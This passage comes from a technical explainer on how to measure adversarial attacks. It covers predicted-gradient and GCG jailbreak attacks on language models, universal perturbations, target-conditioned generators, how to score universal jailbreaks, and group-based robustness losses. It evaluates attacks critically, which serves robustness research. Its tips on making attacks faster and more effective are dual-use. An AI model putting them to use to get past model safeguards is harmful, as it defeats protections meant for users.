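| 294 (the prompts tested) | 0.14 | 0.45 |
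| 2,113 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 8.0 | 0.45 |

Without the training time, the predicted figure would be 9.61 in every row. With it, the predicted figure passes the exact one at about 970 examples. This is earlier than the break-even point for time because the predicted attack's ASR was twice as high in this test.

It is surprising that the estimated gradient did better than the exact one, because the cosine similarity between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was only 0.39. If the model's score were a linear function of its input, an L2 step in the predicted direction would raise the score only about 39% as much as a step of the same size along the exact gradient. A predictor trained on a different benchmark had a lower cosine similarity, 0.33, but an even higher ASR, 20.7%. Yet in the main experiments on the same model and prompts, predicted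 FGM reached only 3.4%. A single large step along the exact gradient is probably a weak attack on these models, so beating it doesn't prove much. The ASR of predicted FGM also depends heavily on how the predictor was trained.

The training time is for one predictor and excludes the search for its settings, which covered 156 combinations of layer and training options. Ciosek and colleagues also chose the norm budget based on the success throughput of the predicted attacks, so a different budget might suit the exact attacks better.

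A predictor works for one model and one kind of prompt, and it may need retraining when the model is updated. This makes it awkward to use in adversarial training, where the model changes constantly. A developer who had to retrain the predictor every few hundred examples would never reach the break-even point.

Older work on generators, networks trained to produce adversarial examples directly, often left out training time. Wang and colleagues report that their trained generator makes 1,000 adversarial digits in 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for FGSM and 1.8 seconds for PGD. Training has two stages, first on ordinary images and then against the target model. If the two stages took an hour in total, the attacker would need to generate 36 million examples to make up that hour against FGSM, and 2.25 million against PGD.

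### Less favourable results

Ciosek and colleagues repeated the embedding attacks on 50 prompts per model from JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests. On Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B, no predicted attack succeeded, whereas ten-step exact PGD succeeded on 30% and 26% of prompts. On Qwen2.5-3B, FGSM's ASR fell from 22.0% to 4.0% with prediction, but FGM's rose from 8.0% to 22.0%.

An attack with an ASR of zero has a success throughput of zero at any speed. The paper reports zero-width intervals for these results, but after 50 failures in 50 attempts the true ASR could still be as high as 5.8% (a one-sided 95% limit). Predicted FGSM on Qwen3-4B produces 59 perturbations a second, so its success throughput could be as high as 3.5 a second, compared with a measured 0.36 for exact FGSM. Fifty prompts are too few to rank the two, because a small uncertainty in a fast attack's ASR becomes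 a large one in its success throughput.

Mixing some of the exact gradient into the predicted one sometimes helped. With 10% exact and 90% predicted gradient, FGSM's ASR on Llama-2-7B rose from zero to 6.0%, the same as with the exact gradient alone. This suggests that the predictions were close to being useful, but computing the exact part still requires the backward pass that the method was meant to avoid.

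Most real attackers can send a model text but can't alter its embeddings, so Ciosek and colleagues also tested Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that adds a string of tokens to the end of a prompt. At each of 25 steps, GCG uses the gradient to propose replacements for single tokens, tries a batch of them with forward passes and keeps the best. Prediction replaces only the gradient, and GCG still needs the forward passes, so perturbation throughput rose by a factor of about 1.5 to 3 instead of 12. The forward passes also filter out bad proposals, which probably explains why ASR hardly changed. On Qwen2.5-3B with HarmBench, ASR was 49.4% with exact gradients and 50.9% with predicted ones, while success throughput roughly doubled, from 0.08 to 0.18 a second.

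### Inputs that arrive on a schedule

If a live camera or microphone delivers *F* frames per second, an attacker has to compute each perturbation within 1/*F* seconds and gains nothing by finishing early. The useful measure is therefore the success rate at a fixed frame rate.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, studied an attacker who hears speech as it arrives and can add noise only to the part still to come. One existing method took about an hour to make a single adversarial recording, so they trained a network to predict the noise by imitating a slow attack. If one prediction takes *t* seconds, the network can keep up with at most 1/*t* data points per second. To handle a faster stream, it has to predict several future points at once, so the predictions for later points in each batch rely on older information.

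*ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) splits an attack's time into an offline budget, before the input arrives, and an online budget, after it arrives. A universal perturbation uses only the offline budget and an ordinary PGD attack uses only the online budget, while ROOM's method uses both. Offline, it attacks a set of images from one class towards one target and keeps the perturbation that correlates best with all the others. Online, it runs PGD from that perturbation until the time is up.

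On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.03, they report a 60% success rate at 200 frames a second, while ordinary PGD reached 60% only at 1.4 frames a second. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.025, the corresponding speeds were 16 and 0.625 frames a second. These speeds were measured on an old graphics card, the Tesla K80, so they are a poor guide to what is possible now.

Another test in the same paper also casts doubt on the CIFAR-10 comparison. With the same norm budget and 12 frames a second, ordinary PGD left the model 21% to 30% accurate, depending on its starting point. By the paper's definition, that is a success rate of at least 70%, at more than eight times the speed supposedly needed for 60%. The offline pattern's advantage is also smaller when the attacks are compared by number of steps. After one step, the model's accuracy was 49% with the offline pattern and 62% with a random start.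 After 20 steps, it was zero with either, so the offline pattern helps when the deadline leaves time for only a few steps.

The reported frame rates also leave out the offline work. The attacker needs a pattern for each pair of original and target class, or 90 patterns for CIFAR-10. The attacker must also know the class of the next image in advance to pick the right pattern.

### An unlimited supply and a fixed pool

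Success throughput multiplied by time gives the number of successes only while inputs last. A spammer can always write another email, so a failure wastes only the time spent on it. But if a security team has a fixed list of 300 prompts, an attack's speed no longer helps once it has gone through the list.

The table applies the Qwen3-4B results to three kinds of prompt supply, ignoring training and checking. It assumes that new prompts are as easy to attack as the tested ones, that the attack tries each prompt once, and that the attacker loses any streamed prompt the attack can't reach in time.

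| Attack | Unlimited supply, one minute | Five prompts arriving per second, one minute | Fixed pool of 300, no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, predicted | 247 successes | 20 | 20 |
| FGSM, exact | 39 | 38 | 38 |
| PGD, 10 steps, exact | 11 | 11 | 107 |

A different attack does best under each kind of prompt supply. With the stream, successes per second equal the ASR times the lower of the arrival rate and the perturbation throughput. Five prompts arrive each second. Predicted FGSM can handle 60, so most of its capacity goes unused. Exact FGSM can just keep up, and PGD misses nine prompts in ten.

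With the fixed pool, predicted FGSM finishes in about five seconds, exact FGSM in about a minute and ten-step PGD in about ten minutes. PGD has by far the lowest success throughput but finds more than five times as many successes as predicted FGSM. Running plain FGSM on the pool again wouldn't find more successes, because it makes the same perturbation each time.

A benchmark's test set is a fixed pool. The rate of 4.11 successes a second on Qwen3-4B comes from about 20 successes in roughly five seconds, and it applies to longer runs only if the attacker has thousands more prompts of the same kind. Wang and colleagues' generator makes its images from random noise, so it never runs out of them, but it can't attack a particular picture that someone gives it.

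## One perturbation or one generator for many inputs

An attacker who already has a universal perturbation can attack each new input with a single addition. There is no gradient to compute and nothing to search for. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, score a pattern *v* by its fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted class changes when the attacker adds it:

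$$\mathrm{FR}(v)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+v)\neq f(x_i)\big],\qquad \|v\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

The formula looks like the one for ASR, but *v* is the same in every term. The rate also counts any change of answer, so an image that goes from a wrong answer to the right one counts as fooled. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a survey, defines the rate in the same way. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) gives 10/255 in the L∞ norm as a popular budget.

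To build *v*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues go through a set of images one at a time. If *v* doesn't yet fool an image, they find the smallest extra change that pushes the image into another class, add that change to *v*, and project the result back inside the budget. They repeat this over the set until the fooling rate on it passes a preset threshold.

### Separate inputs for making and testing

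The rate on the images used to make *v* is therefore partly the attacker's own choice, because the procedure runs until that rate is high enough. Only unseen inputs can test whether *v* is universal. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made their perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and tested them on 50,000 others. These are the L∞ results for four of their six networks:

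| Network | Images used to make *v* | Unseen images | Unseen images, on the five other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

The first two columns hardly differ, so the perturbations made from 10,000 images did not overfit much. The number of images matters a great deal, though. A perturbation made for GoogLeNet from only 500 images fooled just over 30% of unseen ones. Moving to a different network lowers the fooling rate far more than moving to new images does.

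With 50,000 test images, the standard error of a fooling rate of 84% is only 0.16 percentage points, but this applies to a single perturbation. Shuffling the images used to make the perturbation gives a different pattern each time, and its fooling rate may differ too. An evaluator who makes several perturbations and keeps the one that does best on the test images needs a third set of images for the final figure, because that perturbation's test result may be partly due to chance. Some methods use no images to make the perturbation, so every image is unseen.

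### The targeted version

For a universal perturbation that aims at one class *t*, the evaluator leaves out inputs that the model already assigns to *t* and counts how many of the rest end up there:

$$\mathrm{TFR}_t(v)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i)\neq t \ \text{and}\ f(x_i+v)=t\big]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i)\neq t\big]}$$

A classifier assigns one class to each image under a fixed perturbation, so the perturbation's targeted success rates across all classes add up to roughly its fooling rate. With 1,000 classes and a fooling rate of 80%, the average targeted rate can't be much above 0.08%, however the successes are spread across classes.

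In practice, fooled images are spread very unevenly across labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that GoogLeNet's fooled images from most classes moved to one of a few dominant labels, which the procedure had found by itself. They suspect that these labels occupy large regions of image space. An untargeted universal perturbation may therefore be a good targeted attack for a handful of classes and useless for the others. An attacker who needs a particular class has to make a perturbation for it and measure the targeted rate directly.

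### The average over inputs and success on all of them

A fooling rate is an average over inputs. An attacker who needs one pattern to fool every member of a group, such as all the cars in a convoy, needs a stricter measure. Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, use both. They divided the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into random groups, made one perturbation per group within 8/255 (L∞), and attacked an adversarially trained network. The share of groups in which every image was fooled was "mostly zero", so they compared methods by the average instead:

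| Method | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 | Groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 37.5% | 30.3% | 27.4% | 24.3% |
| MinMax | 50.1% | 33.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| TA-MOO | 48.0% | 39.3% | 35.0% | 30.1% |

Uniform gives every image in the group equal weight. MinMax concentrates on the image where the attack does worst. TA-MOO, the paper's own method, shifts weight towards images that the perturbation doesn't yet fool, while aiming to preserve its success on the others. MinMax performs best of the three for groups of four and worst for groups of 12 and 20. A large group probably contains at least one image that no shared perturbation can fool, and MinMax keeps concentrating on that image at the expense of the others.

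An average of 30% is far from success on a whole group. If each of 20 images had an independent 30% chance of fooling the model, all 20 would fool it together about four times in 100 billion. These averages also come from the images the perturbations were made for, so they aren't fooling rates in the sense of the previous section. The averages would probably be lower on new images.

The two measures can also rank attacks differently. Bui and colleagues ran a related test in which one perturbed CIFAR-10 image had to fool four networks. With one of their three loss functions, MinMax fooled slightly more networks on average than TA-MOO (41.2% against 40.4%), but TA-MOO fooled all four at once more often (30.7% against 27.5%).

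### Multi-attacks

In a multi-attack, each image has its own target class. The attacker computes the usual cross-entropy loss between the model's output for each altered image and the class wanted for it, adds up the losses, and divides by the number of images *n*:

$$L(P)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CE}\big(f(X_i+P),\,c_i^*\big)$$

Here *P* is the shared perturbation and $c_i^*$ is the target class for image $X_i$. Gradient descent on *P* lowers the total. Dividing by *n* only rescales it. Fort used the Adam optimiser, a standard variant of gradient descent, against a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The inputs were CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, and the targets were chosen at random from the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

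After 200 steps, the attack had sent every image to its own target in batches of up to about 160 images. In larger batches, it succeeded on more images but a smaller share of them. For example, if a hypothetical batch of 1,000 gave 300 successes, the count would nearly double from 160, while the success rate would fall from 100% to 30%. The rate matters to an attacker who needs every image on a list to work, while the count matters to one who has plenty of images and can use any that succeed.

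Fort gives two reasons for the lower rate. The loss still rewards higher confidence on images that have already reached their targets, and the optimiser can succeed on the easier images in the batch while leaving the harder ones short of theirs. The largest count from a big batch may therefore overstate how many freely chosen images an attacker could move to their targets at once.

This experiment has no perturbation budget. The L∞ norms fell as resolution rose, but even at the highest resolution they were, in Fort's words, "still pretty large compared to the standard 8/255". The result of 160 out of 160 therefore can't be compared with a success rate at 8/255. His plots of the number of successes against the norm are more useful, and can be read like the robustness curves described earlier.

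### How many images can share one perturbation

Fort estimates the largest possible *n* with a simple model. Imagine that the space around an image is divided into *N* regions, in each of which the classifier confidently gives one class out of *C*. A random perturbation lands in some region for every image. The chance that it gives the wanted class for one image is 1/*C*, and the chance that it does so for all *n* is $(1/C)^n$. If there are *N* different perturbations to choose from, the attacker can expect at least one to work as long as

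$$N\left(\frac{1}{C}\right)^{n}\ge 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n_{\max}\approx\frac{\log N}{\log C}$$

Solving the formula for $N$ gives $N\approx C^{\,n_{\max}}$. With 1,000 classes, $N$ is $10^{300}$ regions around each image for 100 images and $10^{480}$ for 160 images. Fort gives a looser estimate of 10 to a power of the order of 100. He concludes that no defence can work by adding every such region to the training data with its correct label.

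The estimate assumes that every class is equally likely, that the outcomes for different images are independent, and that the perturbation always lands in a region of high confidence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found dominant labels, which is evidence against the first assumption. Independence fails for similar images. Fort took 64 copies of one picture and added different random noise to each. Sending these copies to 64 random classes was harder than doing the same with 64 separate pictures, until the noise was strong enough that it hid the original class.

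Using *N* as the number of perturbations to choose from is also a problem, because two perturbations that put the first image in the same region may put the second image in different ones. The attacker may therefore have many more distinct options than there are regions around any single image, and the true number of regions could be far below $C^{\,n_{\max}}$. The formula also concerns whether a suitable perturbation exists, while the experiment measures how many images gradient descent can handle in 200 steps. Fort calls it a toy theory and asks for a more rigorous one.

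In other experiments, the count rose roughly with the logarithm of image resolution and fell when Fort attacked the averaged output of several networks. It was higher for a network trained on randomly shuffled labels than for one trained on real labels, and about the same for random noise as for real pictures. A count of images is therefore meaningful only alongside the resolution, number of steps and perturbation size.

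### Generators that take the target as an input

Older generators aimed at a single class, so an attacker with 1,000 possible targets had to train 1,000 of them. A multi-target generator *G* receives the wanted class *c* along with the image *x*, and its training minimises the average loss over both:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,c}\Big[L\big(f(x+G_\theta(x,c)),\,c\big)\Big],\qquad \|G_\theta(x,c)\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

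The generator's parameters θ stay fixed after training, but the perturbation differs from image to image. Attackers train the generator once, against a substitute model called the surrogate, and then use it for every input.

Generators differ mainly in how they represent the target class. C-GSP uses a plain class label, and CGNC uses an embedding of the class name. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents 2D-TGAF, which uses an image-generating model to turn the name into a small two-dimensional array, so that the perturbation can keep details such as the pointer on a barometer. *Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adapts an image-generating model directly. It changes the picture in six steps, changes it back towards the target class in six more, and then clips the result to the budget.

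The usual score is the mean targeted success rate over eight ImageNet classes, measured on 1,000 images with an L∞ budget of 16/255. Each generator below used Inception-v3 as its surrogate.

| Generator | Success on the surrogate | Mean success on six other networks |
|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | 93.4% | 51.1% |
| CGNC | 96.0% | 52.8% |
| 2D-TGAF | 98.2% | 68.9% |
| Dual-Flow | 90.1% | 74.0% |

Dual-Flow ranks last on the surrogate network it trained against but first on the other networks. Logit, which optimises each image separately, reached 99.6% on the surrogate but averaged only 3.2% on the others. An attacker with white-box access would pick Logit, while one who can't inspect the target would do far better with a generator.

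Chen and colleagues also compared using one generator for all eight classes with using versions specialised for each class. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, specialising raised CGNC's mean success on the other networks from 52.8% to 70.0%, but Dual-Flow's only from 74.0% to 76.8%. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Chen and colleagues report an average of 76.1% for the specialised Dual-Flow, up from 70.8%, but the 76.1% includes the surrogate itself, unlike the other averages in the table. The average over the six other networks is 73.2%, so the gain is 2.4 percentage points rather than 5.3.

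### What the mean over eight classes hides

A mean of 74% over eight classes could come from 74% on every class, or from 98.6% on six classes and 0% on the two others, which the generator can never reach. Chen and colleagues report only the mean, so readers can't distinguish these cases. The lowest of the eight rates would reveal the problem, and all eight would fit in one row of a table.

Testing on more images doesn't make up for testing only eight classes. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 50,000 images instead of 1,000, Dual-Flow's average success rate on the other networks changed from 74.0% to 73.0%, so the rate for these eight classes is well measured. But ImageNet has 992 other classes. If a tenth of all classes were out of a generator's reach, eight classes drawn at random would include none of them 43% of the time. Papers also reuse the same eight classes for consistency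 with earlier work, so designers may gradually tune their generators to those eight.

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, ran a much harder test. They trained generators on 200 ImageNet classes and used the other 800 as targets. Their generator, CD-MTA, receives a picture of the target class instead of its name, and learns to make the altered image resemble that picture in a middle layer of the surrogate. With VGG19 as the surrogate, it succeeded on 62.9% of attempts against VGG19 and 30.3% against ResNet-152. CGNC managed 3.7% and 0.8%, and C-GSP about 0.1% on both. The two tests differ in surrogate and training as well as in classes, but a generator that scores 96% on eight classes seen in training and under 4% on unseen ones can't reliably target every class an attacker might choose.

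The failures were also biased toward classes CGNC had trained on. When Gonçalves and colleagues used CGNC to target only unfamiliar classes, about 30% of the misclassified images landed in one of its 200 training classes, compared with about 20% when they used random noise instead of the attack.

Low averages need a comparison with chance. A generator that ignored the requested class would give each image the same answer every time. If the evaluator then tried all *K* classes as targets, exactly one would match, so the mean success rate would be 1/*K*. (If the test leaves out each image's own class, the rate can be at most 1/(*K* − 1).) This matters for the tests on other datasets, where Gonçalves and colleagues attacked classifiers whose training images the generator had never seen:

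| Dataset | Classes | Rate if the request is ignored | CGNC | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% | 8.5–9.9% | 9.0–13.1% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 10% | 9.8–10.4% | 5.8–6.7% |
| SVHN | 10 | 10% | 9.8–9.9% | 15.7–19.3% |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 200 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9–12.8% |

CGNC's results are what it would get if it ignored the requested target class. CD-MTA does much better than that on house numbers (SVHN) and birds, barely better on CIFAR-10, and worse on STL-10. A 6% success rate on 200 kinds of bird is therefore better evidence of control over the target than 13% on ten classes.

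### Universal attacks on language models

For a language model, the counterpart of a universal perturbation is a single text that makes the model comply with many harmful requests. The attacker writes the text once and changes only the request inserted into it. An evaluator calls the attack universal if it works across a fixed list of requests. GCG, which adds a string of tokens to a prompt, can search for such a text the way a multi-attack does, by summing the loss over several requests and choosing one string that lowers the total.

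An attacker who rewrites the text for every request has something closer to a generator. An attacker who picks the best of many texts for each request has no universal attack, even if every request eventually gets an answer. Success counts in developers' reports often don't show which kind of attack was used. For example, Anthropic's count of 13 broken coding scenarios out of 40 doesn't show whether any one attack would have worked on all 13.

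An evaluator can score a universal attack by the average share of requests it gets answered or by a pass mark, such as most of the list or all of it. If *S* is the number of requests answered on a list of length *R* and *m* is the pass mark, then

$$\text{average}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[S]}{R},\qquad \text{pass rate}=P(S\ge m)$$

Three invented attacks on a list of ten requests show how much these can differ. The "partial" attack always gets the same seven requests answered and never the other three. The "patchy" attack has an independent 70% chance of getting each request answered. The "all-or-nothing" attack gets all ten requests answered on the 70% of runs where it gets past a filter, and none on the other 30%.

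| Attack | Average | At least 6 of 10 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Patchy | 70% | 85% | 3% |
| All-or-nothing | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The partial attack ranks best under one pass mark and worst under the other. The results also depend on the number of tries. With three tries per request, the patchy attack succeeds on all ten requests 76% of the time instead of 3%, while the partial attack still never does.

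The right mark depends on the harm. If the ten requests are separate crimes, seven answers are nearly as bad as ten, and the average is a fair summary. If they are successive steps of one dangerous task, an attacker with nine answers may still be unable to complete it, and only the strict mark measures that danger. Readers learn little from a developer's announcement that nobody found a universal attack unless they know which mark was used, because an attack could still have got nine of the ten requests answered.

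The strict mark also gets harder to meet as the list gets longer. An attack with an independent 90% chance of success on each request passes a list of ten 35% of the time and a list of 20 only 12% of the time. If the mark is "most of the list", the same attack becomes more likely to pass as the list grows. Two developers who both require success on every request are therefore applying different tests if one lists ten requests and the other lists 20.

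When an attack must succeed on every request, a judge's missed successes matter more than they do with repeated attempts at one request, because a single miss is enough to record a failure. If a judge recognises 95% of real successes and its errors are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of passing an attack that worked on all ten requests. Evaluators who use this strict criterion should therefore check by hand the attacks that the judge scored one or two requests short.

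Attackers who know the list can tune their text to it, just as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' procedure runs until it fools enough of its own images. Passing in that case shows that one text works on those ten requests, as a multi-attack works on its batch. To find out whether the attack works on harmful requests in general, the evaluator has to withhold some requests and test the finished text on them unchanged.

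## Goals defined over sets of classes

The attacker who wants cars to brake, the students after the gradebook and the burglars at the vault all have goals that concern classes, not particular inputs. Lin and colleagues cover all three with one definition. Group-based robustness is the probability that a model withstands an attacker whose goal is stated over sets of source and target classes. They modelled it on the experiments that cryptographers use to define security, in which an adversary plays a game with fixed rules and either wins or loses. One round goes as follows:

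1. A sampling procedure draws a set *X* of one or more inputs.
2. The attacker, who knows the model's parameters and the rules, returns pairs (*x*, *x*′), each an input from *X* and an altered version of it.
3. For each pair, the evaluator writes down the true class of *x* and the class that the model gives to *x*′. Together these source-target pairs form a set $\tilde I$.
4. The attacker wins if $\tilde I$ matches one of the allowed sets in a collection $\mathcal{I}$, fixed in advance, and every *x*′ is close enough to its original.

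$$\mathrm{Rob}=1-P\big(\tilde I\in\mathcal{I}\ \text{ and every } x' \text{ is within the budget}\big)$$

The attacker may hand back an input unaltered, so an input that the model already misreads in a useful way counts as a win.

Changing the collection of allowed sets changes the goal. The student example below and the vault example, which has five burglars and five members of staff, both use the numbers from Lin and colleagues' conference talk.

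| Goal | What an allowed set contains | Number of allowed sets |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ten classes | One pair: any class and any other class | 90 |
| Targeted, ten classes | One pair: a class and the target fixed for it | 10 |
| Any of a list: 50 students, 10 instructors | One pair: a student and an instructor | 500 |
| Vault, three staff, each burglar used once | Three pairs: different burglars and different staff | 600 |
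| Vault, three staff, burglars may return | Three pairs: different staff, any burglars | 1,250 |

All-target success can also be defined this way. Each source class has one allowed set, which pairs that class with every target on the list, and the attacker submits the same input several times with different perturbations.

Because $\tilde I$ records pairs of classes, it doesn't show how many inputs produced each pair. If *X* holds 20 pictures of cats, getting one of them classified as a dog gives the same set as getting all 20 classified as dogs, so the game can't include a goal like "fool at least half of these pictures". The closeness rule also compares each input with its altered version separately, so it can't require the same perturbation for all inputs. To study universal perturbations, an evaluator has to add that restriction separately.

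### The traffic-sign test

To test whether the new measure adds anything to the old ones, Lin and colleagues trained networks on GTSRB, a German collection of photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. They used five network architectures and two norm budgets, 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. For each combination they trained 100 networks with the same adversarial training, data and order of examples, so only the random starting weights differed. They then ran a separate 100-step targeted attack for every class on each sign's list.

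In most combinations, group-based robustness varied more between the 100 networks than accuracy, untargeted robustness or targeted robustness. It was only weakly correlated with any of them. The correlation coefficients were all between −0.4 and 0.4 according to the paper's text, but only in most combinations according to a figure caption. Two networks with similar scores on the usual measures can therefore differ in how easily an attacker can make a car brake.

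A coefficient of 0.4 means that one measure accounts for only 16% of the variance in the other, though with 100 networks a correlation that large is very unlikely to arise by chance. The design also makes low correlations more likely, because networks that differ only in their starting weights have similar accuracy, and a measure that hardly varies can't predict much. Across networks with very different defences, untargeted robustness would probably predict group-based robustness better, because the measures constrain each other. On the same inputs and with a perfect attack, group-based robustness for a list of classes can't be lower than untargeted robustness, since every success on the list is also a misclassification. It also can't be higher than targeted robustness for any one class on the list. The test is therefore good evidence that the old measures are no help in choosing between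 near-identical networks, but weaker evidence that they are uninformative in general.

### Three ways to reach any class on a list

An attacker with one input and a list *T* of acceptable classes can run a targeted attack on every class in the list. Lin and colleagues call this the "best guess" attack and use it to measure group-based robustness. The attacker can instead pick one class from the list at random, the "average guess", which takes one run instead of |*T*|. In the terms used earlier, the best guess measures the any-target rate, and the average guess has an expected success rate equal to the pairwise rate.

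The third way is a single run with a loss that accepts any class on the list. Lin and colleagues started from a loss for targeted attacks, the minimal difference (MD) loss. Writing $Z_i$ for the logit of class *i*, and leaving out a tiny constant that guards against ties, the loss for target *t* is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{MD}}=\sum_{i\neq t}\mathrm{ReLU}(Z_i-Z_t)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the loss adds up how far each rival class is ahead of the target. It reaches zero when no class is ahead. The MDMAX loss makes two changes. It uses whichever listed class currently has the highest logit as the target, and it counts only rivals outside the list:

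$$\ell_{\mathrm{MDMAX}}=\sum_{i\notin T}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(Z_i-\max_{t\in T}Z_t\Big)$$

Suppose a 120 km/h sign has four possible classes, and the attacker will accept "stop" or "20 km/h". The logits are invented.

| | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "120 km/h" (correct) | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| "80 km/h" | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| "Stop" (on the list) | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| "20 km/h" (on the list) | 3.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
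| MDMAX loss | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

At the start, "stop" is the highest-scoring listed class. It is 2.0 behind "120" and 0.5 behind "80", which gives a loss of 2.5. The attack changes the pixels to raise "stop" and lower "120" and "80", but the same change raises "20" even more. After one step, "20" is the highest-scoring listed class, so the attack switches to it, and one step later the attack succeeds. An ordinary targeted attack on "20" would have started with a loss of 5.5, including 1.0 for the gap between "stop" and "20", which doesn't matter to the attacker.

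MDMAX is greedy, and the class that leads early on may turn out to be one that the attack can't reach within the budget. The MDMUL loss keeps every listed class in play:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{MDMUL}}=\sum_{t\in T}\ln\sum_{i\notin T}\mathrm{ReLU}(Z_i-Z_t)$$

Without the logarithm, this would be a product, which becomes zero as soon as one listed class is ahead of every class outside the list. Lin and colleagues take logarithms because the product can grow too large for the computer to handle. In the example, the factors start at 2.5 for "stop" and 4.5 for "20". MDMAX pushes up only "stop", while MDMUL pushes up both classes. MDMUL pushes about 1.8 times as hard on "stop" as on "20" because "stop" is closer.

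### Success per input and success per second

Lin and colleagues compared the methods on traffic signs, photographs of 60 people's faces, and ImageNet. They used ImageNet's object classes in place of people because they couldn't train a good enough defence for more than 60 people's faces. The ratios below cover both new losses and every list they tried.

| Dataset | Classes on the list | Success relative to trying every class | Success relative to a random choice |
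|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 3–7 | 0.62–1.04 | 1.04–2.56 |
| Faces | 10–50 | 0.30–1.21 | 1.19–6.22 |
| ImageNet | 10–50 | 0.62–1.15 | 7.37–41.53 |

Trying every class usually fools the most inputs, but some ratios are above 1 because a single run with a new loss can succeed where separate runs fail. Each separate run has a limited number of steps and commits to one class. The exhaustive method therefore gives only an upper limit on group-based robustness. An evaluator can get the strongest result by combining the methods and counting an input as fooled if any of them works.

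The ImageNet ratio of 41.53 also implies that a fooled image could reach at most about 1.4 of the listed classes on average, so a class chosen at random from the list would nearly always be one it couldn't reach. The any-target rate divided by the pairwise rate equals the length of the list divided by the average number of listed classes that a fooled image reaches. The limit of 1.4 follows because the list had at most 50 classes and the new losses did at most 1.15 times as well as trying every class.

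On time, the new losses win easily. These are average times on one graphics card, an RTX 3090, in seconds per batch:

| Batch | Classes on the list | Every class | Random class | MDMAX | MDMUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ImageNet images, L2 | 50 | 279.44 | 5.59 | 5.07 | 5.67 |
| 64 faces | 50 | 845.93 | 16.92 | 15.33 | 16.48 |
| 512 traffic signs, L2, VGG network | 7 | 18.54 | 2.65 | 2.48 | 2.59 |

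On ImageNet, MDMAX was 55 times as fast as trying every class. Even if it succeeded only 62% as often, it would produce about 34 times as many successes per second. Choosing a class at random takes slightly longer than MDMAX and succeeds less often, so it is useful mainly for estimating the pairwise rate.

An attacker with a fixed pool of inputs can get both advantages by running MDMAX on every input and then trying every class only on those MDMAX fails to fool. This fools at least as many inputs as trying every class from the start. At the ImageNet speeds, and with full batches throughout, it also saves time if MDMAX fools more than about 2% of the images.

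#### Stopping at the first success

An attacker who needs only one class from the list can stop as soon as one run works. If *r* of the *K* listed classes are reachable and the attacker tries them in random order, the average number of runs is

$$\frac{K+1}{r+1}$$

If one of 50 classes is reachable, stopping early takes an average of 25.5 runs instead of 50. If four are reachable, it takes about ten. An input that can't reach any of them still takes all 50 runs, so stopping early saves little against a well-defended model. Lin and colleagues timed this on single images. On ImageNet with the L2 norm, stopping early cut the average time by 13%, from 205 seconds to 177, while MDMAX took four seconds. On faces, it cut the average by 57%, from 136 seconds to 58, while MDMAX took 2.6 seconds.

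These times are for attacking one image at a time, which uses a graphics card inefficiently. In the batch test, trying all 50 classes took about 28 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 177 seconds for a single image with early stopping. A sensible attacker would keep the batches and replace each image once it has been fooled. Stopping early doesn't change the any-target rate, but it leaves gaps in the table of inputs and targets, so the evaluator can't calculate the pairwise or all-target rate.

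A compromise is to try only the most promising classes. According to *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, the targeted attacks in AutoAttack try the nine wrong classes in which the model is most confident, even when there are hundreds of others. This may not help an attacker who must reach a class on a particular list. If a list of 50 ImageNet classes were unrelated to the model's confidence, all nine would fall outside it about 63% of the time. The attacker should instead rank only the classes on the list.

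### Guarantees against a list of classes

Researchers can also prove that no perturbation within the budget pushes an input into a listed class. Zhang and Evans (2018) did this in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, before the term group-based robustness existed. They use a matrix with a row for each source class and a column for each target class. Each entry is the harm done when an attacker turns the source into the target, with zero for a harmless change. Their cost-sensitive robust error covers inputs from classes with at least one harmful target, and is the share of these inputs for which at least one such target can't be ruled out. It is a certified counterpart of the any-target rate. Their robust cost adds up the harm of all the targets that can't be ruled out and averages it over inputs. If every harmful entry is 1, this is the average number of listed classes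 that remain possible. When all the lists are equally long, it equals the length of the list times the pairwise rate.

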